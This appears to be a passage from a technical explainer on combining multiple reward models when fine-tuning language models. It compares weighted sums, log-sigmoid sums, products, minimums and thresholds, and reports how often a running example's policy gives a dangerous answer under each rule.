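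Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, including a smooth form of Chebyshev scalarization. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly all of them. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum had this problem, apart from a method that failed to learn at all. So changing the formula helps with some models but not others. Their method keeps the weighted sum and raises a reward's weight when its covariance with the training signal gets too low. This raised final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base from 0.358 to 0.435.

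### Choosing a rule

A plain sum is reasonable when a gain in one quality makes up for a loss in another, as with brevity and detail, or when the developer cares about totals over many answers, such as computing cost. It is also a sensible starting point when the rewards rarely conflict.

The log-sigmoid sum is the best-supported choice when Bradley–Terry rewards conflict and every answer should be acceptable on each quality. It requires a meaningful reference answer for each prompt, such as a stock refusal for harmlessness. The utility-inspired curve is an option when one reward has a known acceptable level that stays the same across prompts.

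Multiplying rewards works for scores with a true zero, such as graded compliance with a written policy, provided that good refusals can also score well for helpfulness. It doesn't work for Bradley–Terry scores, because two scores of −2 have the same product as two scores of 2. Taking the minimum makes sense when there are only a few scores and they are carefully calibrated, and a threshold makes sense for a violation that a classifier can detect reliably.

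None of these rules makes bad answers impossible. In the running example with β = 0.2, the policy gives the full, dangerous answer 38% of the time when trained on the equal-weight sum, 24% with the product and 11% with the minimum. A lower β reduces the rates for the product and the minimum but raises the rate for the sum towards 50%, because the full answer and the refusal tie for the highest total. A developer who can't accept any dangerous answers also needs to check each answer before it reaches the user.
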